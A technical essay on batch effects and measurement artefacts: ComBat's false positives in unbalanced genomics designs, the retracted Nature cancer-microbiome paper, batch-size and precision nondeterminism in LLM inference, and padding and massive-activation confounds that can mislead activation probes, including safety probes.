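Nygaard and colleagues checked this with random numbers, which could not contain a real effect. They substituted them for the measurements in an example from the user guide for sva, the software package that includes ComBat, and kept the example's design. In the example, the user corrects a dataset and then tests for differences between groups. Without real differences, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the procedure inflated the test statistic and produced too many small p-values. They repeated the experiment with the 1:5 and 5:1 design, adding a random batch effect to 10% of 20,000 genes, and again found too many small p-values with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

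The test with random numbers also showed that ComBat's shrinkage is a partial safeguard. It reduces the adjustment, and therefore the false differences, when no batch effect exists and samples are plentiful. The protection is weaker when batch effects vary across genes, which is when a researcher needs a correction, because τ² is then large. The package's maintainers changed the documentation in response to such concerns.

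A 2014 study by Towfic and colleagues shows how large the consequences can be. It compared Copaxone, a brand of the multiple sclerosis drug glatiramer acetate, with a generic version. The team measured gene expression in cells treated with Copaxone (34 samples), the generic (11 samples) or one of 14 other treatments (60 samples). The samples were on 17 chips with six places each, and several chips held only one of the two products. The team used ComBat to correct for differences between chips, gave it the treatment labels, and reported hundreds of differences at a false discovery rate of 5%, a threshold meant to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported.

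Nygaard and colleagues repeated the analysis as published and found 2,011 genes that differed. When they instead left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the statistical model, they found 11. Random numbers in the same layout also produced too many small p-values. But the original team had preprocessed the chips differently and had counted two technical replicates of each sample as separate observations, which strongly affects the results with or without batch correction. The difference between 2,011 and 11 therefore measures the effect of the correction in the reanalysis, and these counts do not reproduce the original numbers.

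It also does not prove that the two products are equivalent. The data could support eleven differences after accounting for the chips. Later analyses of the same data with other statistical models have again found genes that differ.

The second dataset they reanalysed comes from the original ComBat paper. It compares cells in which the gene TAL1 was inhibited with control cells, in three batches of 6 and 2, 3 and 4, and 9 and 6 samples. ComBat followed by a test found 1,003 differences, while a model with a batch term found 377. Imbalance can explain little of this gap, because the effective sample size (6.8) is close to the nominal size (7.2). ComBat's scale adjustment may explain more of it. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* also points out that the third batch consisted of technical replicates of samples from the other two, so the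 30 measurements were not independent.

### Cancer types in the microbiome data

In 2020 Poore and colleagues published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*. They searched for microbial DNA and RNA in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour sequencing data. They reported distinct microbial signatures in tissue and blood for most major cancer types, and proposed using these signatures to diagnose cancer. Most of their classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate.

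Several sequencing centres had produced the data, so the team corrected for technical differences with Voom-SNM and trained the main classifiers on the corrected values. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, argued that this correction had added a signal to the data that identified the cancer type.

Their most striking example is Hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any trace of it. After normalization, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value as low. A classifier could identify most of these cancers from this value alone, and the virus was the most important feature in one of the published models.

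Gihawi and colleagues then selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero and gave a classifier the corresponding normalized values to distinguish each of 32 cancer types from the rest. Median sensitivity (the share of target-cancer samples identified) was 94%, and median specificity (the share of other cancer samples rejected) was 90%. For 14 of the 32 types, the classifier did at least as well as the published one.

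They also found an error in the raw counts. The original team had compared sequences with a database that lacked the human genome but included unfinished bacterial genomes, some of which contained stretches of human DNA. Human sequences therefore matched bacterial genomes. In 156 bladder samples, the original counts averaged 560,000 *Streptococcus* sequences per sample, and the reanalysis found 36.

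The original team defended its work in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. It pointed out that the normalization software had not received the cancer types. Within each sequencing centre, it also trained separate sets of classifiers on the raw counts and on the corrected values. Both sets performed equally well, relied on similar microbes, and got worse when the team shuffled the labels. A newer correction method designed for microbiome data gave similar results.

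Comparing cancers within one centre is a good test because it rules out differences between centres. It shows that the raw counts already carried information about cancer type, so the correction wasn't the only source. But it doesn't show that the information came from microbes, because human sequences miscounted as bacteria could also differ between cancers. The team replied that only about 1% of the genomes in its database were contaminated, and that it still found cancer-specific signals after cleaning the data and applying its critics' pipeline. However, even a few contaminated genomes can produce many false matches. Gihawi and colleagues searched one bladder tumour against a database of four genomes, all of the bacterium *Waddlia*, and obtained 197,811 matches. Adding the human genome to the database reduced these to 174.

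The normalization could have added information about cancer type to the data without receiving cancer type as input. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a review, reports that ten of the cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, were sequenced only at the University of North Carolina. Another centre contributed only four types. Cancer type and centre therefore overlapped heavily, so an adjustment for centre also carried information about cancer type. This can't fully explain the shrimp virus, though, because a value common to the whole centre would have marked all ten types.

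Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, offered a more innocent explanation. Both had also worked on the defence. Microbiome researchers often divide each count by the geometric mean of all counts in the same sample and take the logarithm. Zeros have no logarithm, so they first add a tiny constant. A microbe that is absent everywhere receives the value log(constant / geometric mean), which depends on the rest of the sample. In a simulation with 50 samples in each of two groups, the typical geometric mean was 0.018 in the first group and 0.0009 in the second. With a constant of one millionth, the absent microbe received about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second, which separated the groups perfectly even though the transformation used no labels and no other samples.

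The same transformation reproduced the association with cancer type for three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted, including the shrimp virus. Austin and Korem stress that this does not validate the original study or its normalization. Salzberg, the critique's senior author, accepted the theoretical argument in his *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025) but called it a straw man, because the critique had never rested on this point alone.

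Austin and Korem are right that informative values in an empty column do not prove that labels leaked into the data. This weakens the classifier experiment, from which Gihawi and colleagues concluded that the signal arose purely from normalization. But dividing by each sample's own geometric mean would ordinarily give 71 samples 71 different values, so it does not explain the identical number in the adrenal cancers. A link between an absent microbe and a cancer also need not be biological, since the rest of the sample may differ because of the sequencing centre or misclassified human DNA.

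*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all the authors. The notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), states that some of the findings "are affected and the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". It does not specify whether the normalization or the human sequences mattered more. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that the senior author, Rob Knight, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the retraction was warranted but that the main conclusions were true.

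Later work makes the second part of that statement hard to accept for these data. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* covers 5,734 samples from the same archive and finds that many of the published counts were more than 1,000 times too high. At least a dozen other studies had used those counts. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin reanalysed their own study with an updated pipeline, could not reproduce its results and retracted the paper, as they explain in *Retraction Note*.

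### Balancing the design or modelling the batch

The safest remedy is a balanced design, because the errors in the batch estimates then cancel. Neither the drug comparison nor the cancer archive was balanced. For an existing unbalanced dataset, Nygaard and colleagues recommend leaving the measurements uncorrected and including batch as a term in the final statistical model. The standard errors from this one-step correction reflect how poorly the design separates group from batch. Two-step correction instead removes the estimated batch effects first, then analyses the corrected data as if there had been no batches.

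Johnson, ComBat's first author, later helped to measure the difference in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*. The paper uses simulated data for 20,000 genes, of which 2,000 truly differed between cancer and control samples. The simulation copied the layout of a real bladder cancer study with 57 samples in five batches, three of which contained only cancer samples or only controls. The table gives the share of unaffected genes that each analysis wrongly reported as different at the 5% level.

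| Analysis | No batch effect | Small shifts only | Small shifts, small scale differences | Small shifts, large scale differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.9% | 34.0% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
| Batch in the final model | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| ComBat, then a test without batch | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| ComBat+Cor | 0.4% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

Nygaard and colleagues' formula predicts the ComBat result well when the batches differ only by shifts. The two mixed batches, whose samples are split 14 to 4 and 15 to 4, give an effective sample size of 6.3, compared with a nominal 11.9. The expected error rate is 15.5%, close to the simulated 14.6%. ComBat was still far better than no correction, which produced errors in about a third of the unaffected genes.

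ComBat did better than one-step correction when the batches differed strongly in scale. In that setting, one-step correction's error rate rose to 8.1% and it detected 90% of the real differences, while ComBat, which models each batch's scale, detected 98% with fewer errors. A standard model with a batch term assumes equal noise in all batches, so an analyst should check that assumption before relying on the model.

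ComBat+Cor, the last row of the table, accounts for the uncertainty of the correction in the final test. Subtracting an estimated batch effect makes each corrected value depend on the other samples, so the values are no longer independent. The resulting correlations follow from the design. If H is the matrix that turns the raw measurements into estimated batch effects and I is the identity matrix, the correlation matrix is (I − H)(I − H)ᵀ. ComBat+Cor computes this matrix and passes it to a regression method for correlated data. The correlation matrix has no inverse, so the method adds a small amount of artificial noise. In one setting, adding far too little noise reduced the share of real differences detected to 18%.

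With small shifts and small scale differences, ComBat at a nominal false discovery rate of 5% reported 3,264 genes, of which 39% were false. ComBat+Cor reported 2,001, of which about 4% were false. In the glatiramer data, ComBat found 1,928 genes and ComBat+Cor found none. Like the one-step analysis, which found 11 genes, this suggests that most of the apparent differences came from the correction. *Assumption-Lean Post-Integrated Inference with Surrogate Control Outcomes* (2024) also addresses valid testing after combining datasets. It treats ComBat's model as a special case of one that allows more general unwanted variation than a fixed shift for each batch.

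If only corrected data are available, an analyst can calculate the ratio of nominal to effective sample size from the sample counts in each batch. Nygaard and colleagues consider results reliable when this ratio is close to 1. Running the full procedure on random numbers with the same layout is a more direct check, because it includes whatever else the software does. Nygaard and colleagues also suggest reducing the data to the effective sample size to see whether the findings persist, or treating the results as a ranked list of candidates for further study.

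These remedies work better for tests of group differences than for classifiers and clustering, which often have no final model that can include a batch term. For a classifier, including a probe on activations, the simplest equivalent is to train and test within one processing batch, as the cancer team did in its defence. This requires batches that contain both conditions.

Neural-network corrections still have that requirement. Harrar and Shaham train a network to compress each measurement into a code from which a second network cannot predict the batch. They prove that a perfectly trained code keeps all the biological information, but only under the independence assumption mentioned earlier. If most samples in one batch are cancers and most in another are controls, a code that reveals the condition also helps to predict the batch. Training the network to hide the batch then also pushes it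 to discard the condition.

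## Batch size and numerical precision: how far activations and probe verdicts move

The batch effects in the genomics cases came from separate sequencers, chips and sequencing centres. In activation analysis, two processing batches may differ only in how many prompts the model processed at once, or in how many digits the computer kept. These differences shift most activations slightly, but in the most detailed study so far they almost never changed a probe's verdict on the same text. Verdicts changed more often when the model was generating text, because rounding changed what it wrote. The study did not test the design most likely to produce a false finding, in which one class of prompts runs at a different batch size from the other.

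### Why batch size changes the numbers

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, and anything in between rounds to the nearer of the two. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In fp32 both orders give the same total for this example, but the order can still change other sums.

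*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order of additions depends on batch size because of how a graphics processor divides its work. The processor has many cores that run in parallel. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole vector by itself. In a small one, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across cores and then combines the partial totals, which changes how the numbers are grouped. For matrix multiplication, the fastest processor instructions work on blocks of a fixed size, so the software may also switch to other instructions when the batch is too small to fill a block.

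Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads, a common explanation that would make results vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab disputes it. When its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was bitwise identical. But one row of a product came out differently when they computed it alone than when they computed it with 2,047 other rows. A difference caused by batch size is therefore repeatable, so rerunning an extraction with the same settings will not reveal it. Changing the software or hardware can still alter the numbers. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does not guarantee bitwise identical results across releases or platforms.

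### Prompt processing and generation

While a model processes a prompt, the text is fixed, so rounding can only shift the activations. During generation, the model adds each token it picks to the text. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one it picks, and all later activations then belong to a different text.

In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 listed his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

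Yuan and colleagues measured how much benchmark results vary with hardware and batch size. They ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. In bf16, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point across the configurations, compared with 2.2% in fp32. On a harder set, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across configurations was 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32. The harder set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the first set, which is larger, the standard deviation in bf16 was about 1 point.

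Computing in fp32 takes about twice as much memory and time as bf16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to fp32 just before each multiplication. Their method used 34% less memory than full fp32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test workload slowed from 26 seconds to 42. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such routines slow down the whole workload, even if only part of it needs repeatable results. This slowdown matters more to a company serving millions of users than to a researcher who extracts a dataset once.

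SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer batch-invariant routines, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and vLLM's guide *Batch Invariance*. Researchers should check that the option works on their own model and hardware. In a student project, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the initial version of vLLM's routines, and none of the small models they tried gave batch-invariant results on their machines. They did not test the model for which the developers had claimed success.

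### How far activations and verdicts moved

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Alizishaan Khatri measured how these differences affect probes. Khatri extracted activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in fp32, fp16 and bf16. The texts were film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, text messages labelled spam or not, and unlabelled questions used only to compare activations. Khatri recorded activations at four layers and four token positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

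The analysis includes 768 probes, a third of them linear and the rest small neural networks. Khatri trained each one at batch size 4 in one format and tested it in the other configurations. Khatri counted changed verdicts by applying the same probe to two runs of the same text. This count used only probes trained on fp32 activations from the final layer.

The table shows the effects of changing only the batch size. The relative change is the length of the difference between two activations divided by the length of the first.

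| Format | Median relative change at the last prompt token | Verdicts that flipped at the last prompt token | Texts with a different 20th generated token | Verdicts that flipped at the 20th generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0 (Llama, Qwen); 0.00005% (Gemma) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| fp16 | 0.17% (Llama); 0.13% (Qwen) | 0.018% | 3.6% | 0.63% |
| bf16 | 1.3% (Llama); 1.0% (Qwen); 0.49% (Gemma) | 0.14% | 25% | 3.6% |

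For Llama and Qwen, the change was about eight times as large in bf16 as in fp16. This is consistent with bf16 keeping three fewer binary digits, which makes its rounding steps 2³ = 8 times as coarse. In fp32, none of 201,960 probe verdicts flipped.

For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly more than switching from fp32 to bf16 did (0.49% against 0.44%). Two bf16 runs each have their own rounding errors, while an fp32 run has almost none, so comparing two bf16 runs can involve more total error.

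Across all changes of batch size and format, 0.076% of verdicts (about one in 1,300) flipped at the last prompt token. Khatri and Chan earlier reproduced safety probes across several model families in *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?* (2026). According to Khatri, they also found that batch size left prompt activations largely unchanged.

At the 20th generated token, 2.76% of verdicts flipped. Khatri then separated the texts where both runs had produced the same tokens from those where they had diverged.

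| Token that the probe reads | All verdicts that flipped | Flipped, same tokens | Flipped, diverged tokens | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.9% | 0.31 |

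At the 20th token, diverged texts made up about a fifth of the comparisons but about 96% of the flips. When the tokens matched, the flip rate stayed between 0.12% and 0.15% at all three generated positions. Even these rates may overstate the effect of rounding on the probe, because Khatri could compare tokens only at the four recorded positions, and some "matching" texts may have differed between those positions.

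Researchers studying generated text can avoid most of this instability by generating each text once, saving it, and feeding the saved text back to the model as a prompt, so that rounding can no longer change the text.

Changing the batch size in bf16 altered 2.1% of the first generated tokens but only 0.14% of probe verdicts on the same activations. Khatri's explanation is that the top candidates among some 100,000 tokens often have nearly equal scores, while most texts lie well away from a probe's decision boundary.

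### Why accuracy hides flips

Accuracy depends on how many verdicts are correct, not on which ones. Suppose a probe judges 1,000 texts, and a new configuration turns 14 correct verdicts into errors and 13 errors into correct verdicts. This changes 2.7% of the verdicts but lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

Khatri's results follow this pattern. At the 20th token, the share of flipped verdicts was about nine times the average change in accuracy. The flips were nearly balanced, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points, so the probes still ranked the texts in nearly the same order. Such flips have little effect on a study that reports only overall accuracy or AUROC. They matter more if someone acts on individual verdicts or selects the texts a probe flagged to study them more closely.

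### Does the noise have a direction?

Rounding can distort a comparison between classes most when it shifts activations consistently in one direction. Khatri tested for a drift that grows with batch size by comparing runs at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16. In all 224 comparisons in fp16 and bf16, the distance from 4 to 16 was much closer to the average of the 4-to-8 and 8-to-16 distances than to their sum. A steady drift in one direction would have made it equal to the sum, whereas independent rounding errors at each batch size would produce the observed result.

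A fixed offset for each batch size could also make all three distances equal. This would happen if size 4 shifted every activation by one constant vector, size 8 by a second and size 16 by a third, with the three vectors equally long and at right angles to each other. The study's measures of overall geometry cannot rule this out, because they subtract each run's average activation before comparing runs, which removes any constant offset. The balanced flips are better evidence against such an offset, but only along the directions that the probes used.

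The average difference between each prompt's activations at batch size 16 and batch size 4 could settle whether batch size causes a systematic shift. With 10,000 prompts, averaging would shrink independent errors to about a hundredth of their size but leave a constant offset unchanged. Khatri does not report this average, so the current evidence supports the claim that batch size causes no cumulative drift, but not the stronger claim that it causes no systematic shift.

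### When the format fails

Gemma-3-4B failed outright in fp16. Some of its activations exceed 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. Unsloth, which makes software for training models, had already found that Gemma 3's activations became infinite in fp16. Further arithmetic on infinite values can give undefined results. In Khatri's runs, all the output scores and every activation from the middle layer onward were undefined, on every dataset and at every batch size. Only the earliest of the four recorded layers still had ordinary numbers.

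Khatri discarded all the fp16 results for Gemma, which reduced the number of probes from the planned 864 to 768. Such a failure is easy to find if the software reports undefined values. It is more dangerous if a later script replaces them with zeros, because a probe would then perfectly separate a class extracted in fp16 from one extracted in bf16.

### Limits of the measurements

For Llama and Qwen, comparing fp32 with a 16-bit format also means comparing two types of processor, because the fp32 versions did not fit on the one Khatri used for the other runs. Only Gemma gives a clean estimate of the effect of format, and only for fp32 against bf16. The comparisons between batch sizes avoid this problem because each used a single type of processor. But the perfect agreement in fp32 may not hold for other processors or routines. When Thinking Machines Lab computed the same row alone and in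 a large batch, the result changed even in PyTorch's default 32-bit format.

Both tasks were also fairly easy. Probes on the prompt classified about 98% to 99% of the text messages and 86% of the film reviews correctly. Many safety monitors must make subtler distinctions and keep false alarms very rare, so more texts may lie close to their decision boundary. Batches of 4 to 16 are small for a commercial service, and larger batches may use different routines. Khatri trained each probe only once, so it is unclear whether the largest change in accuracy at the prompt, 0.47 percentage points, is more than retraining the same probe from another random starting point would produce.

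### Different batch sizes for the two classes

Khatri changed the configuration between training and testing but always treated both classes alike. Lu did the same with batches of four and two. Khatri's results suggest that this kind of change does little harm.

Suppose instead that all the unsafe prompts ran in compute batches of 4 and all the safe ones in batches of 16. Batch size and label would then be completely confounded, and a probe trained on these activations could separate the classes by any constant offset between the two batch sizes. Khatri's probes could not learn such an offset because both classes had the same batch size during training, so their stability does not show that a probe trained on confounded data would not rely on one.

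The risk depends on how much of the rounding difference is common to all prompts. In an invented example, an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, and the rounding difference in each is 2% of that coordinate's standard deviation. If the difference were the same for every prompt, the best linear probe would separate the classes by 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of 0.82 with no real difference between the classes. If only a tenth of the rounding difference were common, the AUROC would be 0.54. If none of it were common, a linear probe could not use it to separate the classes. In practice, the gain from combining coordinates would again be smaller.

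The configuration used to run a model can leave recognizable traces in its outputs. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, trained a classifier to identify which of 18 combinations of processor, number format and attention routine had produced output scores from Llama-3.1-8B. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Batch size also affected the scores enough to require a separate analysis for each common size. However, the classifier examined the sign, exponent and fraction of many numbers separately. For example, a value computed in bf16 and stored in fp32 has zeros in its last 16 bits. A program that inspects bits can easily detect this, but a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the values.

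Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, identified inference systems from the generated text alone. They sent the same prompts to 30 combinations of software and hardware. With random sampling switched off, their classifier identified the serving software, attention routine and processor every time. When they trained it on batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and tested it on 256, it still identified them in 68% to 99% of cases. The deviations are therefore systematic enough to recognize. But because every system received the same prompts, the classifier could learn how the answers to particular prompts differ between systems. In the confounded design, each prompt runs in only one configuration, so a probe cannot learn prompt-specific deviations. It would need a pattern that many prompts share, and neither study tested whether single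 activations contain one that a linear probe can use.

A researcher could create this design by accident if one class has longer prompts. Longer prompts need more memory, so fewer fit in a batch. Suppose a script fills each batch up to 8,000 tokens. If the safe prompts have 500 tokens each and the unsafe ones 2,000, the safe prompts will run in groups of 16 and the unsafe ones in groups of 4, even though the researcher used the same script and settings for both. A script that halves the batch size whenever memory runs out can have the same effect, perhaps without recording it. This problem could not appear in Khatri's data because every text was padded to 128 tokens.

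The computations would still differ if every batch had the same number of prompts. Longer prompts give the routines more tokens to process, and some software splits a long prompt into several passes, which can change the order of the additions. Wimbauer and colleagues included long prompts in their tests for this reason.

The noise may also be larger for the class processed in smaller batches. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more at smaller batch sizes in the one reasoning model they examined in detail. A linear probe gains little if the classes differ only in how widely they scatter around the same average, but a neural-network probe could in principle learn that difference.

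Rounding would probably be the smallest problem in such a dataset. The activations may reflect prompt length directly, and if the software pads prompts to a common length, shorter prompts also get more padding. A probe could use length or padding to separate the classes, even if the batch size were fixed.

The batch-size part is at least easy to measure. The researcher can rerun some of the safe prompts in batches of 4 and apply the trained probe to both versions. If the scores of these technical replicates move towards those of the unsafe prompts, how far they move shows how much of the apparent difference between the classes came from batch size.

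## Padding, start tokens and tokenizer differences

Mistakes with padding, start tokens or tokenization can change activations far more than rounding, which usually changes them only slightly. These mistakes can change which tokens the model processes or which vectors the researcher keeps, and most produce no error message. Several also affect short prompts more than long ones, so a difference in prompt length between two conditions can cause a difference in their activations. Library guides and user reports document many examples, but there is much less evidence that such mistakes have changed research results.

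### How the attention mask hides padding

Models pass information between tokens through attention. At each layer, every token takes a weighted average over the tokens it can access, with weights that add up to one. The attention mask sets the weight of padding tokens to zero. Without the mask, a model that spread its attention evenly over a sentence of 8 tokens and 11 padding tokens would give 58% of the weight to padding.

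Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* guide demonstrates this "silent error" with BERT, a model in which every token can access all the others. For a sequence of one token, the model's two output scores are −0.10 and −0.41. With five padding tokens and no mask, they are 0.13 and −0.17. Adding the mask restores the original values. The error raises both scores by almost the same amount, so the gap between them stays near 0.30 and checking only the predicted class would not reveal the error.

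The tokenizer normally creates the mask, but the researcher has to pass it to the model. Hugging Face explains that its library does not build a mask from the tokens because some models have no padding token and some users want the model to attend to padding. When a model has no padding token, researchers often reuse its end-of-text token. GPT-2 uses one token number for start, end and padding, according to TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to a popular library for extracting activations. A script that masks every occurrence of that number would also hide real start and end tokens. The documentation page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module* describes a safer rule that treats only the unbroken run of that number at the padded edge as padding.

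The side of the padding matters in models that generate text, because their tokens can access only earlier positions.

| Situation | Padding before the text | Padding after the text |
|---|---|---|
| The mask is missing | Real tokens attend to the padding | Real tokens are unaffected because they come first |
| Position numbers count the padding | Real tokens get numbers that are too high | Real tokens keep their correct numbers |
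| The script reads the last position | It reads the last real token | It reads padding for all but the longest prompts |
| The script averages all positions | The average includes padding | The average includes padding |

Wrong position numbers matter most in models such as GPT-2, which adds a different vector to the token at each position. With 11 padding tokens in front, the first word would receive the vector for position 11 instead of position 0. TransformerLens uses the mask to correct both the position numbers and the attention, according to comments in its source listing, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), so a wrong mask can cause errors in both. Many newer models use rotary encodings, which depend on the distance between tokens, so shifting all the real tokens equally has little effect on them.

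Padding on the wrong side is easy to see in generated text. In Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs*, a model continued "1, 2, 3" with a long string of threes when the padding came after the prompt, and with "4, 5, 6" when it came before. According to the note on a Transformers code change, *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, the library's tokenizers pad after the text by default, but its text-generation tool now pads before it for decoder-only models. Padding after the text is fine for extracting activations if the script finds the last real token. The blog post *I blame the tokenizer* describes how to find it by adding up the ones in the mask, so a sum of 6 means the last real token is the sixth.

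### What exposed padding does to activations

Himelstein and colleagues measured the effect of a faulty mask in ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put between 0 and 128 padding tokens in front of each prompt and set the mask so that the model processed them as real text. For 128 harmless prompts, they compared the activations with and without padding by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and averaged the results over all layers. Similarity dropped significantly in Llama-2 7B and 13B, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which are older or smaller models. The Gemma models were robust to the padding.

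The team also tracked the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and it drifted in much the same way. Both classes received the same amount of padding. A shift common to all prompts would cancel in the subtraction, so the padding must have moved the activations for harmful and harmless prompts differently on average.

A third measure, the silhouette score, is higher when the 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts form more clearly separate clusters. It showed no clear trend as padding increased, though it fell slightly in most models. The two sets of prompts came from different datasets, so part of the separation may reflect differences between the datasets, which padding may not reduce.

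Himelstein and colleagues exposed the padding on purpose, so their results show the effects of the mistake but not how often researchers make it. Anyone reading the output of the worst-affected models would notice it. Llama-2-7B, for example, gave an empty answer to "Are you a human?" with eight padding tokens and produced gibberish with 16. A researcher who only extracts activations could miss the mistake because they have no output to read.

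### Unequal padding

Shorter prompts get more padding when they are batched with longer ones. Suppose the unsafe prompts have 10 tokens, the safe ones have 50, and every compute batch contains both. If the padding comes before the prompt and the attention mask is missing, only the unsafe activations shift, and a probe can learn to treat that shift as a sign of harmfulness.

Matching the average lengths does not solve the problem if the script runs the classes separately. Suppose both classes average 20 tokens, but the safe prompts all have exactly 20 while the unsafe ones range evenly from 5 to 35. The safe prompts need no padding, but the unsafe ones need about 15 padding tokens on average if each compute batch contains a prompt near the maximum length. A correct mask removes the effect in both examples, apart from rounding noise.

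### The very large activation at the first position

Length can affect the activations even when the padding is correct. In most models, one or a few tokens, usually including the first, have far larger activations than the rest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the activation vector at the first position generally has a norm (magnitude) more than ten times that at other positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named the phenomenon and found that attention concentrates on these tokens.

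According to TransformerLens, attention weights must add up to one, so an attention head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token. A start token can take that weight harmlessly, so the first real word can carry information.

The large activation contains little information about the prompt. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced it in Qwen3-4B, which has no start token, so it appears on the first token of the text. That token's activation is of ordinary size until layer 7, where it grows several hundredfold. It then stays nearly the same through the middle layers and across different inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that in nearly all models tested, the first token develops such an activation regardless of which token it is. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention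 applies the same transformation to it in every prompt.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the large activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models disappear when the start token is missing. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Llama-2 the position matters rather than the start token. This difference could help explain the padding results. In Llama-2, exposed padding in front of the text may take over the role of the first token, while in Gemma the start token may keep that role. Himelstein and colleagues did not test this explanation.

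### How averaging turns length into a signal

Suppose the first token's activation has a norm of 1,000 and points in the same direction in every prompt. Averaging over all tokens divides its contribution by the number of tokens, so it adds 100 to the average of a 10-token prompt and 20 to that of a 50-token prompt. If the unsafe prompts have 10 tokens and the safe ones have 50, this token makes the two classes differ by 80 along that direction, even if the model represents nothing about safety.

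Suppose everything else varies along that direction with a standard deviation of 5. The classes are then 16 standard deviations apart, and a probe can separate them perfectly. Much smaller differences in length would still matter. Prompts of 20 and 22 tokens receive 50 and 45.5, which gives an AUROC of about 0.74 from length alone.

A researcher can avoid this by reading only the last token or by leaving the first position out of the average. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of tools for interpreting Gemma 2, excluded activations from start, end and padding tokens. The choice of which remaining tokens to average can also change a probe's result.

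Excluding the first position does not always remove the very large activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the activation variance lies along the single direction with the most variance. Excluding the first position reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which means that other positions in Qwen also have very large activations. *House of Cards* reports that in Mistral-7B without a start token, the large activation is on the first full stop, so its position depends on the text. Checking the activation norm at every position shows which tokens are affected.

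Such a dominant direction can also make a poor analysis look good. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a small number of learned features. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the variance. But they failed to reproduce a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, which was only about 0.1% of the total but should contain most of the information about the text.

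### Skipping early positions in GPT-2

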